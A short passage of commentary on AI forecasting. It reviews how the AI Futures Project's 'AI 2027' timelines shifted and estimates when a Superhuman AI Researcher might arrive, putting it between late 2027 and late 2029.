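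The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, the group then pushed its dates back by years in its December model, and it has since returned to nearly its original dates. An error of two or three years in either direction would be normal for such forecasts. The group now predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher within about a year. If that takes one to three times as long as predicted, as with the company leaders' predictions, it will arrive between late 2027 and late 2029.
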